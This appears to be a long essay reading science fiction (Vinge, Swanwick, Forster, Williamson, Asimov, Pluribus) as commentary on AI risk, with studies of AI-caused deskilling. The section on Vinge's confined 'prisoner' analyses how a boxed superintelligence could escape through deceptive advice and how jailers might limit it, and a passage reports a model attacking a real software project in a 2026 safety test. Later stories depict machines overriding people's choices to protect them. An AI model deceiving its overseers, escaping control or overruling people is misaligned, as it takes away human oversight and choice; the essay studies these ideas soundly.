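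The Countermeasure first pulls the boundary between the Zones inwards, until conditions around the planet resemble those near the Transcend. It draws power from the local sun, which goes dark. For a few minutes, this speeds up the Blight's approaching fleet. Then something more powerful than the Powers answers the signal, and the boundary rushes back out, expanding the Slow Zone by thousands of light-years. This strands the fleet thirty light-years away. Other ships have already destroyed all its vessels with engines suited to slow space, so the rest can travel at only about 3% of the speed of light and will need a thousand years to arrive.

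Every civilisation in the path of the wave also falls into the Slow Zone. Their ships stop, and so do the machines that kept many of them alive. Ravna, a librarian on the rescue mission with Pham, expects the wave to kill a million civilisations. Trillions of people die. Pham dies with the Countermeasure. The refugee children survive but lose the "thinking tools" they grew up with. None of the people caught in the wave had agreed to it, and most had nothing to do with the Blight.

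According to SuperSummary, Ravna cannot know whether the wave rose high enough to reach the Blight itself, but she chooses to believe that it did. The cure therefore did certain harm for a benefit she had to take partly on faith. *An Expert Review* considers the idea that the Countermeasure is the real villain, but concludes that this doesn't fit the text.

Stopping the Blight requires a larger sacrifice at each stage. At the beginning, the researchers could have stopped it by giving up a profitable dig. After it got onto the network, the recommended treatment was to destroy the infected solar systems. By the end, the only remedy is to sacrifice a large part of the galaxy. The sacrifice is smallest when the evidence is weakest. Giving up the dig in the first month would have looked like throwing away a fortune over a joke about mummies, and most archives presumably aren't traps. Someone who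 always stops early will therefore be wrong most of the time, and the policy makes sense only if the rare disaster is bad enough to outweigh all those lost fortunes. It plainly is in Vinge's galaxy. Elsewhere, the answer depends on how likely and how severe the disaster would be, and we can't estimate either from a novel.

### The prisoner who thinks a million times faster

In his 1993 essay, Vinge answered Drexler's hope that people could use confined machines safely by calling confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own home, with only a limited data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that, over a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

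At this ratio, one minute for the jailer is a million minutes, or about 1.9 years, for the prisoner. If the jailer takes ten seconds to read a message, the prisoner waits almost four months. An eight-hour shift gives the prisoner more than 900 years to think.

Vinge added that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. But three weeks outside would be about 57,000 years for the confined mind, so burnout would do little to make confinement safer. This mind is also only weakly superhuman, and one that was better in quality, not just faster, might not need the extra time.

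Vinge also objected to Drexler's other method, built-in rules. He thought rules strict enough to make a machine safe would leave it clearly less capable than one without them, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous machine.

This is plausible when the danger falls mainly on other people, but less so when it falls on the buyer. A company gains little from a brilliant adviser that may ruin it, and customers do pay for safe cars. Vinge's objection also leaves out limits that bind everyone equally and can't be evaded, like the limit on machine intelligence in the Slow Zone. Such a limit gives nobody an incentive to cheat, though Vinge didn't believe any law on Earth could work that way.

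Vinge's argument is very short, but it still has admirers. The online post *satchlj's shortform* quotes the passage about the prisoner and calls Vinge "remarkably prescient". The argument, however, depends on several assumptions that the comparison with a prisoner makes easy to miss.

### What the prisoner needs in order to escape

One assumption is that speed is enough for escape. Vinge's prisoner gets twenty years of thinking time in about ten and a half minutes, but few people serving twenty-year sentences talk their way out. The prisoner also learns about its jailers only from what they send, and they write at human speed. If they send ten messages a day, it waits centuries of its own time between them. It can use that time to polish its replies, but probably with smaller and smaller gains. Vinge himself doubted that a dog's mind could reach a human insight merely by running faster.

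The jailers may also control when the prisoner runs. It gets 1.9 years of thought in a minute only if someone leaves it running for the whole minute. If they run it for 60 millionths of a second per question, it has one minute to think about each question and can't think in between. The jailers then get only a minute's worth of thought per answer.

Human prisoners are also a poor comparison because their guards don't need their advice, whereas people would build a superhuman machine in order to use what it told them. This is the best part of Vinge's argument. His prisoner can escape without persuading anyone to release it, by giving advice that its jailers want to follow and that has a consequence they fail to notice. The High Lab's researchers fell for this when they followed the archive's recipes, although those recipes didn't depend on speed.

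How easily the trick works depends on what the jailers ask. If they ask for the factors of a large number, they can check the answer by multiplying the factors together, without trusting the machine. If they ask for the design of a faster computer network, they may have no way of finding everything the network will do. Jailers who asked only questions whose answers they could check would be much safer, but they would have to give up a lot of what they built the machine for.

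A small risk in each piece of advice can add up. Suppose that each piece the jailers act on has a chance *p* of letting the prisoner out, and that the chances are independent. After *n* pieces, the probability that it is still inside is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each piece of advice carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of escape, the jailers have about a 90% chance of still holding the prisoner after a hundred pieces of advice, but only about a 37% chance after a thousand. Treating these risks as independent is a simplification, because the risk could fall as the jailers learn from near misses or rise as the prisoner learns about the jailers.

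All of this requires some channel out. The people confining the machine could remove the risk by never looking at its output, but then they would have no reason to run it. So Vinge was right to call confinement impractical instead of impossible. Nearly every measure that makes the machine safer, such as a narrower link, less running time or simpler questions, also makes it less useful. Vinge's dispute with Drexler is about whether a safely confined machine would still be useful enough to be worth having, and Vinge gave no argument that it wouldn't be.

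Vinge's argument also assumes that the machine would want to escape. He asks readers to imagine themselves in the cell, and anyone would want to leave, but a machine might not. If its makers had succeeded in giving it the aims they intended, it would have no reason to deceive them. Confinement matters when the makers are unsure whether they succeeded, and Vinge's comparison removes that uncertainty by giving the machine a human's wish for freedom.

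The novel makes the jailers' position much worse than the essay does, partly for drama. The Blight has conquered once before and left complete instructions for its own revival. The High Lab is in a region where physics permits almost anything, so once the Blight hurries, more changes in a few seconds than in ten thousand years of human civilisation. The Blight is also exceptionally hostile. Ravna believes that virtually all Powers have better things to do than exterminate lesser beings. The story therefore implies that one superintelligence like the Blight might be enough to cause a catastrophe, not that every superintelligence would be like it.

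The Blight's abilities also vary with the needs of the plot. It takes over the fleeing frigate in milliseconds, yet its fleet never manages to take over the heroes' ship. In his working notes, Vinge foresaw that some readers would find this inconsistent, and he left it alone. (He has a partial defence, since the Blight had planted a back door in the frigate beforehand.)

### How far present systems resemble the prisoner

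One objection to Vinge is that no existing AI system is like his prisoner or the Blight. Present systems write much faster than people do, but nowhere near a million times faster. At a hundred times human speed, a minute outside would be an hour and forty minutes inside, and an eight-hour shift would be about 33 days. That is enough time to prepare a very careful answer, but far less than the roughly 900 years the same shift would last at a million times human speed. A chatbot also computes only when it has something to process, so it does no thinking while its user reads the reply, much like the machine whose jailers control the clock. Agents that work on a task for hours are closer to Vinge's picture.

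Present systems are not unified either. The Blight is one mind with one purpose across thousands of light-years, whereas a company's AI model runs as many separate copies that generally don't know what the others are doing, and rival companies run different models. A million copies working for a minute do 1.9 years of thinking in total, but no copy can build on the others' work unless somebody connects them. This separation lets people use one system to check another, which Vinge's jailers cannot do. The advantage shrinks as companies put agents to work in large teams.

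The reply is good on speed and unity, though neither is a fixed limit, but it is weaker on the channel out. Vinge imagined jailers who allowed their prisoner a narrow link and studied whatever came through it. Companies now routinely let AI agents use the internet and write and run software, because agents without that access can't do much of the work customers want. A system with that kind of access already has a way out and doesn't need centuries of thought to find one. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model made by Anthropic attacked a real software project, although the institute reported no resulting harm.

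## Swanwick's picture of humanity absorbed into a networked mind

Vinge's Blight takes over whole populations to use them. Michael Swanwick imagined a quieter outcome, in which people go on living and working as parts of a single mind. In *Vacuum Flowers* that mind is the Comprise, which has already absorbed everyone on Earth. *Stations of the Tide* takes place much later, on a distant planet where officials try to keep people from getting dangerous technology.

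### The Comprise and its neighbours

When *Vacuum Flowers* opens, everyone who has not been absorbed into the networked mind lives in space. According to Peter Tillman's retrospective of Swanwick's work, *Vacuum Flowers et. al.* (2000), the asteroid settlements practise frontier capitalism, Mars is a collectivist state, the space between Earth and the Moon is lawless, and the people at the far edge of the solar system lead a comfortable rural life that Swanwick does not show directly. Swanwick said he wanted all these governments to be flawed in the way real ones are.

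Critics describe the Comprise differently. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls Earth "AI-run", while Tillman describes a group mind that has absorbed the people, with AI and the network carrying communication between them. Someone could in principle remove an AI that ruled over people and free them, but a mind made up of the people themselves has no separate ruler to remove.

One detail of the plot suggests that the absorption is incomplete and that each brain can still support a separate person. EBSCO's *Vacuum Flowers by Michael Swanwick*, a reference entry on the novel, mentions a black-market drug, sold in something called a shyapple, that disables members of the Comprise by restoring their separate identities.

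The people outside aren't very secure in their own identities either, so Swanwick isn't contrasting a nightmare on Earth with freedom in space. They have "wetware", a technology for rewriting personalities, and most of them spend the working day running a personality that their employer has installed. They can usually get the old one back. Police who need more officers for a raid can imprint the job on whoever is nearby, and the Martian government programs its citizens to serve the state.

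Sources disagree about who the heroine is. In EBSCO's summary she is Eucrasia Walsh, a wetware expert who tries on a new commercial personality called Rebel Elizabeth Mudlark, likes it, and runs away with it. In a review that Reactor quotes, the critic John Clute says instead that Rebel has died, somebody has recorded her, and she now occupies another woman's body. The opening line, "She didn't know she had died", favours Clute's reading. Both accounts fit the events, and the choice between them depends on whether a person goes with the body or with the personality. The same uncertainty applies to the several billion people on Earth who have been absorbed into the networked mind.

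Rebel flees the corporation that wants her back. She finds work scraping vacuum flowers off the outside of space habitats and joins Wyeth, who has four personalities in one head. Wyeth is dedicated to opposing the Comprise, but he accepts a contract to move a space structure to Mars using the Comprise's technology and staff.

### Integrity and the bargain

The Comprise has better physics than anyone else but stays on Earth because any large piece of it that travels far enough away will turn into someone else. wmconnolley (2013), in *Film review*, a page of blog posts that also covers both of Swanwick's novels, says the Comprise wants to be able to send off lumps of itself without their falling apart into something that is no longer Earth.

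Ordinary physics makes this problem plausible. Light needs about 0.07 seconds to cover the 20,000 kilometres to the far side of the Earth, so the parts of a planet-wide mind can answer one another almost at once. Light takes about three minutes to reach Mars at its closest. If the members of such a mind exchanged thoughts ten times a second, a group on Mars would complete 1,800 rounds among themselves before the first message from Earth arrived. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so a colony there would make its own decisions long before it heard Earth's response. It would also start out knowing everything that Earth knew, which would make it a formidable rival.

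The Comprise needs "integrity", which in the novel means a personality that will hold together under any conditions. Rebel learns that she has it when she travels to Earth in cold storage, which normally dissolves an implanted personality, and wakes up still herself. Only a great master of wetware could have made such a mind, so she concludes that she is a "wizard's daughter", whose maker has sent her out with a message she can't remember.

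Meanwhile, Wyeth has gone down to Earth to organise an attack. His group lands on an artificial island and doses members of the Comprise with the shyapple drug, with some success, until robots surround the last four attackers. The Comprise sends a representative to negotiate, who in wmconnolley's account is a child with no arms. Rebel has accidentally taken some of the drug, and it brings back her memory of the message, an offer to sell the secret of integrity. The Comprise buys the secret with all of its advanced science, including the means to reach the stars. Rebel's home habitat prepares to leave the solar system, and she goes with it, taking a reluctant Wyeth along in cold storage.

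Both sides get what they wanted, which is unusual for a story about a hive mind, but the humans have sold part of their protection. Before the sale, a fact about minds helped keep them safe from the Comprise, much as the Zones protect Vinge's human characters, and that protection didn't depend on trust. Afterward, they are protected mainly by the size of the universe and their fast ships. One wizard decided to make the offer, and nobody in the asteroids or on Mars had a vote.

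wmconnolley also thinks that the Comprise, with the technology it has, could easily have destroyed the other humans, and finds the novel's explanation for why it stayed put only partly convincing. If so, the space settlements survived because it didn't care to destroy them, and the bargain changed less than it seems to. A footnote on the same page compares Earth's wish for integrity with Plato's wish for a society that never decays, which the philosopher Karl Popper attacked. The comparison is a good one, because a mind that can't split into separate parts can't be argued out of anything by a part that has begun to think differently.

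### The Division of Technology Transfer

The hero of *Stations of the Tide* is an unnamed civil servant in the Division of Technology Transfer, which decides what machines people on planets may have. It denies the planet Miranda fabricators, nanotechnology devices that can build almost anything. His superior, Korda, suspects that a Mirandan magician called Gregorian has stolen forbidden technology, and sends the bureaucrat down to find him.

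Tillman writes that the later novel "appears to be set" in the future of the earlier one, and wmconnolley writes that the two share a universe "rather vaguely". The main link is a scene partway through the mystery in which the bureaucrat talks to an avatar of Earth in Miranda's planetary system. wmconnolley found the scene powerful and memorable but doubts that it makes much sense to anyone who hasn't read *Vacuum Flowers*. The scene fits the bargain, since a mind with integrity could keep a piece of itself that far from home. It also shows the bureaucrat, who spends his career stopping single devices, what a network became when nobody stopped it. Otherwise, a reader can follow either book without the other.

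Korda's own argument for the ban doesn't mention Earth. In the opening chapter he warns that the Division cannot let through even one "self-replicating technology", because planets are fragile. Some arithmetic shows why he says *one*. A machine that copies itself once a day will have more than a billion descendants in thirty days. Suppose that smugglers try to land a hundred such machines and the Division catches 99 of them. With ordinary contraband that would remove 99% of the harm. Here it delays the billionth machine by less than a week. A ban of this kind works perfectly or hardly at all. (*Vacuum Flowers* contains a mild example. Engineers designed the flowers of the title to eat rubbish in space, and people like Rebel now spend their lives scraping them off.)

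Korda also explains that the Division has little power on the planet. The bureaucrat has asked for authority to act, but its government, which resents intrusions, has refused. He may not carry a weapon, arrest anybody, or suggest that he could force a suspect to cooperate. He complains that he can only walk up to Gregorian and ask for the stolen goods back.

The planet Miranda is about to flood. Every two centuries the Jubilee Tides drown most of the land, and the native animals change into forms that can live in the sea. Gregorian advertises on television that he can do the same for people. Miranda once had intelligent natives, the haunts, who could change shape in this way. Ginsberg (2019), in *Stations of the Tide by Michael Swanwick*, says that an earlier tide killed all of them by accident and that the settlers still feel guilty about it. Clute is more careful in the *Introduction* to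 the current edition of the novel, writing that nobody knows whether any haunts are left. Clute is also uncertain about the crime itself, because the reader never really learns what Gregorian took, or whether he took anything.

The Division works in the Puzzle Palace, a virtual headquarters where staff can send out several copies of themselves at once to attend meetings, follow up leads and report back. On the planet, they can also appear through mechanical bodies. The copies, called surrogates, aren't quite the same as the people they represent. In the opening scene, Korda's surrogate fidgets with the candy dish and the hanging plants, though Korda in person is heavy and slow. The bureaucrat thinks surrogation brings out a fussy little man whom Korda normally keeps "drowned in flesh". A copy that has been away for an afternoon already differs somewhat from its original, but nobody in the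 Palace seems to mind, presumably because the copies return. The Comprise feared this kind of divergence on a larger scale.

SFcrowsnest's *Stations Of The Tide by Michael Swanwick (book review)* observes that all this makes the self look arbitrary, at least to Gregorian. He has personal reasons for thinking so. The bureaucrat discovers that Korda is Gregorian's father and made him as a clone of himself so that the two of them could keep looking for living haunts. Somebody inside the Palace has also been passing information to Gregorian. An agency that keeps dangerous technology from everyone else still has to give its own staff access to it, and some of them will have private obsessions.

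Near the end, Gregorian captures the bureaucrat and chains him to a wall, where the tide will drown him. They then share a drug that merges their identities for a while, and the bureaucrat feels how much Gregorian hates his father. This is the only joining of minds in the book that resembles the Comprise. It doesn't make Gregorian any kinder, and he leaves the bureaucrat chained to the wall.

The bureaucrat's briefcase, a portable AI that can manufacture things, arrives, frees him, and chains up Gregorian instead. As James Schellenberg points out in Strange Horizons, the ending works because everyone, including Gregorian, has been sure the bureaucrat would never break the rules. In what wmconnolley considers a gloriously funny moment, the bureaucrat tells the briefcase for the third time to build something illegal. He then sets the briefcase free, uses "shaping agents" inside his own body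 to turn himself into a sea animal, and jumps into the ocean. SFcrowsnest takes the novel's last sentence to mean that he is going to look for Undine, a woman he met during the investigation.

The briefcase is a better servant than anything in Vinge's novels, but its obedience protects only its owner. The briefcase will make forbidden technology if the bureaucrat insists. Only his habit of following the rules has kept Miranda safe from it, and he gives up that habit in the last chapter.

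### A catastrophe without a death toll

Together, the two books suggest a kind of catastrophe that most discussions of extinction leave out. People usually measure a disaster by the number of dead. If everyone on Earth joined a single mind, just as many human bodies might be alive the next day, and farms and factories might produce as much as before. But no one would have a life of their own, and the people absorbed would be unlikely to complain, because none of them would disagree with the rest.

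People might also join the networked mind willingly. A link that lets people share what they know is useful, and it becomes more useful with every person who joins. Each improvement to the link could benefit whoever accepts it, until one leaves no separate person to decide about the next. This could happen without anyone intending harm, and a rule against hostile machines would not cover it.

On this view, the remaining safeguard is something like the Division, an agency that reviews technologies before they spread and refuses some of them. Swanwick shows the hardship this causes. The bureaucrat looks out of an airship window and sees rich families having their houseboats towed upriver early, while the rates are low, and is depressed by the mud and poverty below him. People will have to send their pets and livestock off the planet or kill them. Fabricators would presumably make an evacuation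 much easier. The Mirandans suffer for the ban every two hundred years, though most of them will never see evidence of the disaster it prevents.

This is the strongest form of the position, but it depends on the looser of the connections between the books. If Earth's fate is part of the Division's history, its officials can cite a terrible precedent, but a reader of *Stations of the Tide* alone has only Korda's word that planets are fragile.

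### The case for lifting the ban

One can read the same novel as an attack on the Division. Clute calls the setting a "coercive galactic federation" and describes Miranda as chafing under the bureaucrats who quarantine it. Korda calls the case a test of the whole idea of technology control, as though the idea itself needed protecting. The people who enforce the ban enjoy everything they forbid, living in space, traveling by surrogate, and carrying fabricators in their luggage.

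The bureaucrat's last act is the best evidence for this reading. Gregorian tells people who are about to lose their homes to the sea that he can adapt their bodies to live in it, and the Division sends the bureaucrat to hunt him. The bureaucrat's own body really does have this ability, and when the water rises he uses it and swims away. wmconnolley came to dislike this ending on rereading the book. The magicians of the Tidewater push the bureaucrat around for most of the story, and then he does what they only pretend to do. wmconnolley compares this to a revenge of the nerds, though a Mirandan might judge it more harshly.

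The ban also helps create customers for Gregorian. People who could get a safe, tested way of living underwater would have no reason to trust a wizard on television. With no legal alternative, they can't compare his offer with anything. wmconnolley notes how easily the people in this novel are fooled into destroying themselves.

But Gregorian's conduct weakens the case for releasing the technology. He tries to murder an unarmed official, and if his treatment is a fraud, those who take it will drown. Giving the Mirandans a real treatment safely would require a body much like the Division to test it, license it, and make sure that it couldn't copy itself. So the argument against the ban is much stronger for a treatment that changes one body than for a machine that builds more of itself. The Division treats the two alike, and this may be its real mistake. The same distinction applies to the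 bureaucrat's own conduct. Changing himself into a sea creature endangers nobody else. But he also releases a briefcase that can build proscribed technology, on the planet he came to protect from it, and that is hard to defend unless one thinks the ban was wrong all along.

The critics Damien Broderick and Paul Di Filippo, quoted in Reactor, saw Vinge's Singularity as one of the ideas in *Stations of the Tide* and thought the book anticipated the posthuman futures of the British writer Charles Stross. Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) makes controls on technology look both cruel and useless. In the novel, which Glenn (2020) summarises in *Diamond Age 75 (72)*, a travelling civilisation of uploaded minds arrives at a backward colony and hands out machines that can build anything, in exchange for information and entertainment. Scarcity soon disappears, and the repressive government that owns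 the colony sends for the military.

In Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), the guardians have a better case. The Division is a military force that protects humanity from post-human AIs, and Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*, notes that it is planning to strike first at an enemy whose aims it can't understand. A policy of never letting an AI through can lead to such a strike. If a single failure is fatal and the other side's aims can't be understood, waiting always looks riskier, and the guardians may destroy something that meant no harm.

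### Vinge's pack minds

Vinge's Tines, a species of dog-like aliens, show that minds can join without destroying persons. Each person is a pack, usually of four to eight animals, that think together by exchanging very high-pitched sounds.

Sound limits how large such a person can be. It travels at about 340 metres a second, so a thought takes 0.03 seconds to cross ten metres and about three seconds to cross a kilometre, and by then it is too faint to hear. A pack that spreads out too far can no longer think as one mind. If two packs come too close, each hears the other's thoughts mixed with its own and neither can think properly, so they keep their distance even in conversation. These limits keep the Tines from merging into one person, so they live as many persons who can trade, quarrel and fall in love.

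Radio removes the limit. A radio signal crosses half the Earth in 0.07 seconds, in which time sound travels about 23 metres. People linked by radio across the whole planet would therefore face no more delay than a pack spread across a large garden. Late in Vinge's novel, the Tines make cloaks that carry their thoughts by radio, and a pack wearing them can be in several places miles apart and still be one person. Density can have a similar effect. In the tropics, huge numbers of Tines live pressed together, and individual packs dissolve into a mass that the northerners regard as mindless.

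Tines also treat a person's survival as a matter of degree. When a member dies, the pack can take in a new one, which leaves it slightly different. Woodcarver, a ruler, has kept much the same character for centuries by breeding replacements from within the pack, though this has led to inbreeding. The method is a slow and clumsy version of what Swanwick called integrity. A schoolteacher takes in two members of a murderous tyrant's pack, and the teacher's and tyrant's personalities struggle inside the combined pack for much of the book, rather as Rebel and Eucrasia do inside one head.

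This offers human beings little comfort. Tines are barely anyone until they join and become a person together, whereas a human who joins the Comprise is already a person and could lose that. The Tines do suggest that the number of linked minds matters less than whether the linking stops. A group of six Tines is one person among others, while the Comprise has no neighbours on Earth and nothing to stop it from spreading across the whole planet.

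### *Pluribus*

Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus*, first shown on Apple TV in 2025, returns to the question and makes the merged side much more attractive. A virus joins the minds of everyone on Earth except about a dozen people. The Joined share all their knowledge, so any of them can fly an aeroplane or perform surgery. War has ended. The Joined are cheerful, don't lie about what they are doing, and will do almost anything for the people who remain separate. Carol Sturka, a misanthropic novelist, wants to reverse the joining and is baffled that most of the other holdouts don't.

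The Joined cannot harm any living thing. As magichumanism explains in *Some Thoughts on Pluribus*, they won't slaughter an animal or even pick an apple, so they face mass starvation. They stretch their supplies by processing the dead into a drink. Carol discovers this and rushes to expose it, but the Joined have already explained it fully and regretfully to another holdout.

The same essay points out that fear of hive minds has usually followed the politics of the day. In Robert Heinlein's *The Puppet Masters* (1951), the narrator wonders whether anyone would notice if the mind-controlling aliens had taken over Russia. *Vacuum Flowers*, with its regimented Mars, is a book of the 1980s, and readers who dislike the Comprise may partly be drawing on the hostility toward the Soviet Union that they learned then. This is a reason to examine their revulsion, though it doesn't show that it is mistaken.

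magichumanism also reads the Joined as a portrait of a chatbot, agreeable and stocked with everything that anyone has ever written, and guesses that they can't create anything new. They are thrilled when Carol starts another romance. The guess goes beyond what the first season establishes. If it is right, though, the loss of separate people would eventually hurt the merged mind as well, because it would have no one left to learn from.

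The Joined develop a version of the virus that will work on the holdouts. They can't bring themselves to pick fruit, yet they are prepared to end Carol's separate existence, so they evidently don't regard joining as a harm. Carol does, and no fact known to either side would settle the disagreement.

### Whether the merged have died

If what matters is how many separate people there are, merging eight billion into one is about as bad as killing all but one of them, however healthy the bodies look. But nearly everything has survived if what matters is that the memories, skills and affections continue somewhere, and much of it is better off, since nobody in the merged mind is lonely or ignorant of what a neighbour knows. Neither view is silly, and people switch between them in ordinary life. For example, a man may say that he is a different person since his illness without thinking that anyone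 has died.

The Joined remember being separate and say that being joined is better. Their testimony is some evidence because they have experienced both, but joining may have changed their standards along with their circumstances, and they would say the same thing if it had destroyed their judgement. Carol can't judge either, because she has only ever been separate.

Swanwick's shyapple, a drug that temporarily separates members from the Comprise, allows for a better kind of witness, someone who has been inside and come out. If the members who recover are recognisably the people who went in, with their old loves and grudges, then the Comprise did not kill them, and merger looks more like a very long sleep. But a member born into the Comprise has no earlier self to go back to. The drug would then create a new person, and letting that person sink back into the whole when the drug wears off might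 be the nearest thing to a killing in the story.

So much depends on whether people can leave the merged mind, and on what is left of them when they do. The surrogates in the Puzzle Palace routinely split off and return, and Tines survive losing one member and gaining another. The Comprise traded everything it knew for integrity, so that no part of it would ever go its own way. If a merged humanity let its members leave, and took them back if they chose to return, it could fairly claim to have changed rather than died. But this test assumes that the merged mind still contains someone capable of wanting to leave.

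## Stories in which people come to depend on machines

In an older group of stories, machines harm people just by being useful, without absorbing them as the Comprise did. People may lose skills because machines do the work for them, or machines may protect people so closely that they have no choices left. Machines may also manage the world so well that nobody can check whether they still do it for people's benefit.

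In *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about a country that has banned most machinery, the English novelist Samuel Butler explained why people would let themselves become dependent on machines. The ban goes back to a scholar who expected readers to object that machines can't reproduce. He answered that red clover can't reproduce by itself either, because it needs bumblebees to carry its pollen, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system. People help machines reproduce in the same way, by building more of the ones that serve them best, so the machines people need most will multiply, even though no machine wants anything. The scholar feared that man would become a parasite on the machines, an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". The Erewhonians fought a civil war over this and destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

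Butler's argument, which the computing pioneer Alan Turing later cited, explains why useful machines spread. It doesn't show that they do harm, since bees benefit from the clover they pollinate.

### Skills that nobody practises

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. Vashti is content to lecture from her cell and hates travelling to see her son Kuno, who has found his own way to the surface. The authorities later abolish the respirators people need to visit the surface. Forster writes that people served the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". Each worker knows one small part of it, and nobody understands the whole.

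When faults appear, people complain to a committee and then get used to the faults. Eventually the apparatus that repairs the Machine also needs repair, and nobody knows how to fix it. The Machine stops, and everyone who depends on it dies. Kuno believes that some people still live on the surface.

Forster's Machine is deadly partly because it has been so reliable. People stay in practice at coping without a machine if it breaks down every week, but nobody will be prepared for the first serious failure of one that has run perfectly for a century.

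In Vinge's *The Children of the Sky*, people survive losing their machines but can't accept the loss. The refugee children from the High Lab grew up with "thinking tools", near-superhuman software that did much of their reasoning with them. They now live in the Slow Zone, where the best computer is a crippled starship that seems to them about as clever as a pocket calculator. They think writing programs by hand is for small children. They also expect the ship to produce medical cures on request, and don't understand how much slow experimentation a cure requires.

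Their leader, Nevil Storherte, promises them better medicine and takes control of the ship from Ravna, the librarian who has been planning for the Blight's arrival. His faction convinces itself that the Blight's fleet is a rescue party and that the Countermeasure was the real evil. The children miss their tools with good reason, since people are sick and the old machines could have cured them. But their need has also distorted their judgement of the danger. Nearly half of them eventually follow Nevil to a separate settlement.

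Vashti and most of these children had never learned how to do things, rather than having learned and then forgotten. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly distinguishes skills people already have from skills they are still forming, and finds that trials have mostly tested the latter.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence about established skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. Zhou (2025) summarises the study carefully in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

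Budzyń's team compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the AI system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

The study didn't assign patients at random to the "before" and "after" groups, so the groups differed. Men made up 38% of the earlier group and 45% of the later one, but that can't explain the fall in the detection rate, because men are more likely to have adenomas and the rate should have risen. The more troubling gap is that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. They may have been hurrying on the days without AI, which would be a change in effort, not a loss of skill.

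*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced growths fell significantly, and says this is hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This argument is only half convincing. The average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, which is nearly the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced growths barely changed, so if the doctors did get worse, it was probably at spotting the less dangerous ones.

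*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp (any growth, not only an adenoma) of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
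|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors, who were still using AI on other days, may have shown a temporary effect that fades once the system is gone. That is plausible, but the trial can't rule out a modest lasting loss. The experienced doctors' results are statistically consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. These doctors also gained nothing from using the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

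### People who are still learning

The evidence of harm is stronger for learners. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. The researchers gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of problems, then removed it without warning. On three final fraction problems, people who had used the AI got 57% right, compared with 74% for those who never had it.

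Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers had excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, because weak participants could get through practice by using the AI's answers. So the researchers ran a second experiment that tested ability before anyone saw the AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, it was 76% against 89%.

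In the second experiment, people who mostly asked for answers scored 65% at the end, while those who asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker than the randomised one. But it fits the results of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for more help when it was made cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone.

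These effects come from sessions of about 15 minutes, with the test immediately afterwards. Liu's participants earned the same however well they did, so some of the drop may be irritation at losing the assistant. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with software developers that is closer to real work. Developers who used AI finished in about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for those who coded by hand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a quiz afterwards, the AI users averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The gap was widest on finding errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise an AI.

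However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, although it retrospectively compared only six doctors. Trainees still have to look at a polyp that an AI points out, whereas learners have nothing left to do when an AI gives them the answer to a fraction problem.

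### Protection that removes choice

People could keep their skills and still lose the chance to use them. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), Underhill sells simple household robots in a small town until a competitor arrives with sleek black humanoids. Their directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They work for free, soon replace the police and the bank tellers, and put Underhill out of business. They also forbid anything that might hurt anyone, and they perform brain surgery on people who resist to make them happy.

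Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids after another of his discoveries led to a war that destroyed his planet. He designed them so that people couldn't misuse them, which is why he can't stop them himself. He and Underhill try to destroy the humanoids' home world and fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up content and remembers nothing. Underhill sits with folded hands as they drive him home, because they have left him nothing to do.

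Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics could also make robots overprotective. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. If you told a robot to go away while you climbed a ladder, the First Law would override your order because you might fall. Asimov addressed this problem in "Little Lost Robot", also published in 1947. Robots in the story keep dragging workers away from harmless doses of radiation, so their makers build a few without the words about inaction, but those robots turn out to be dangerous in another way.

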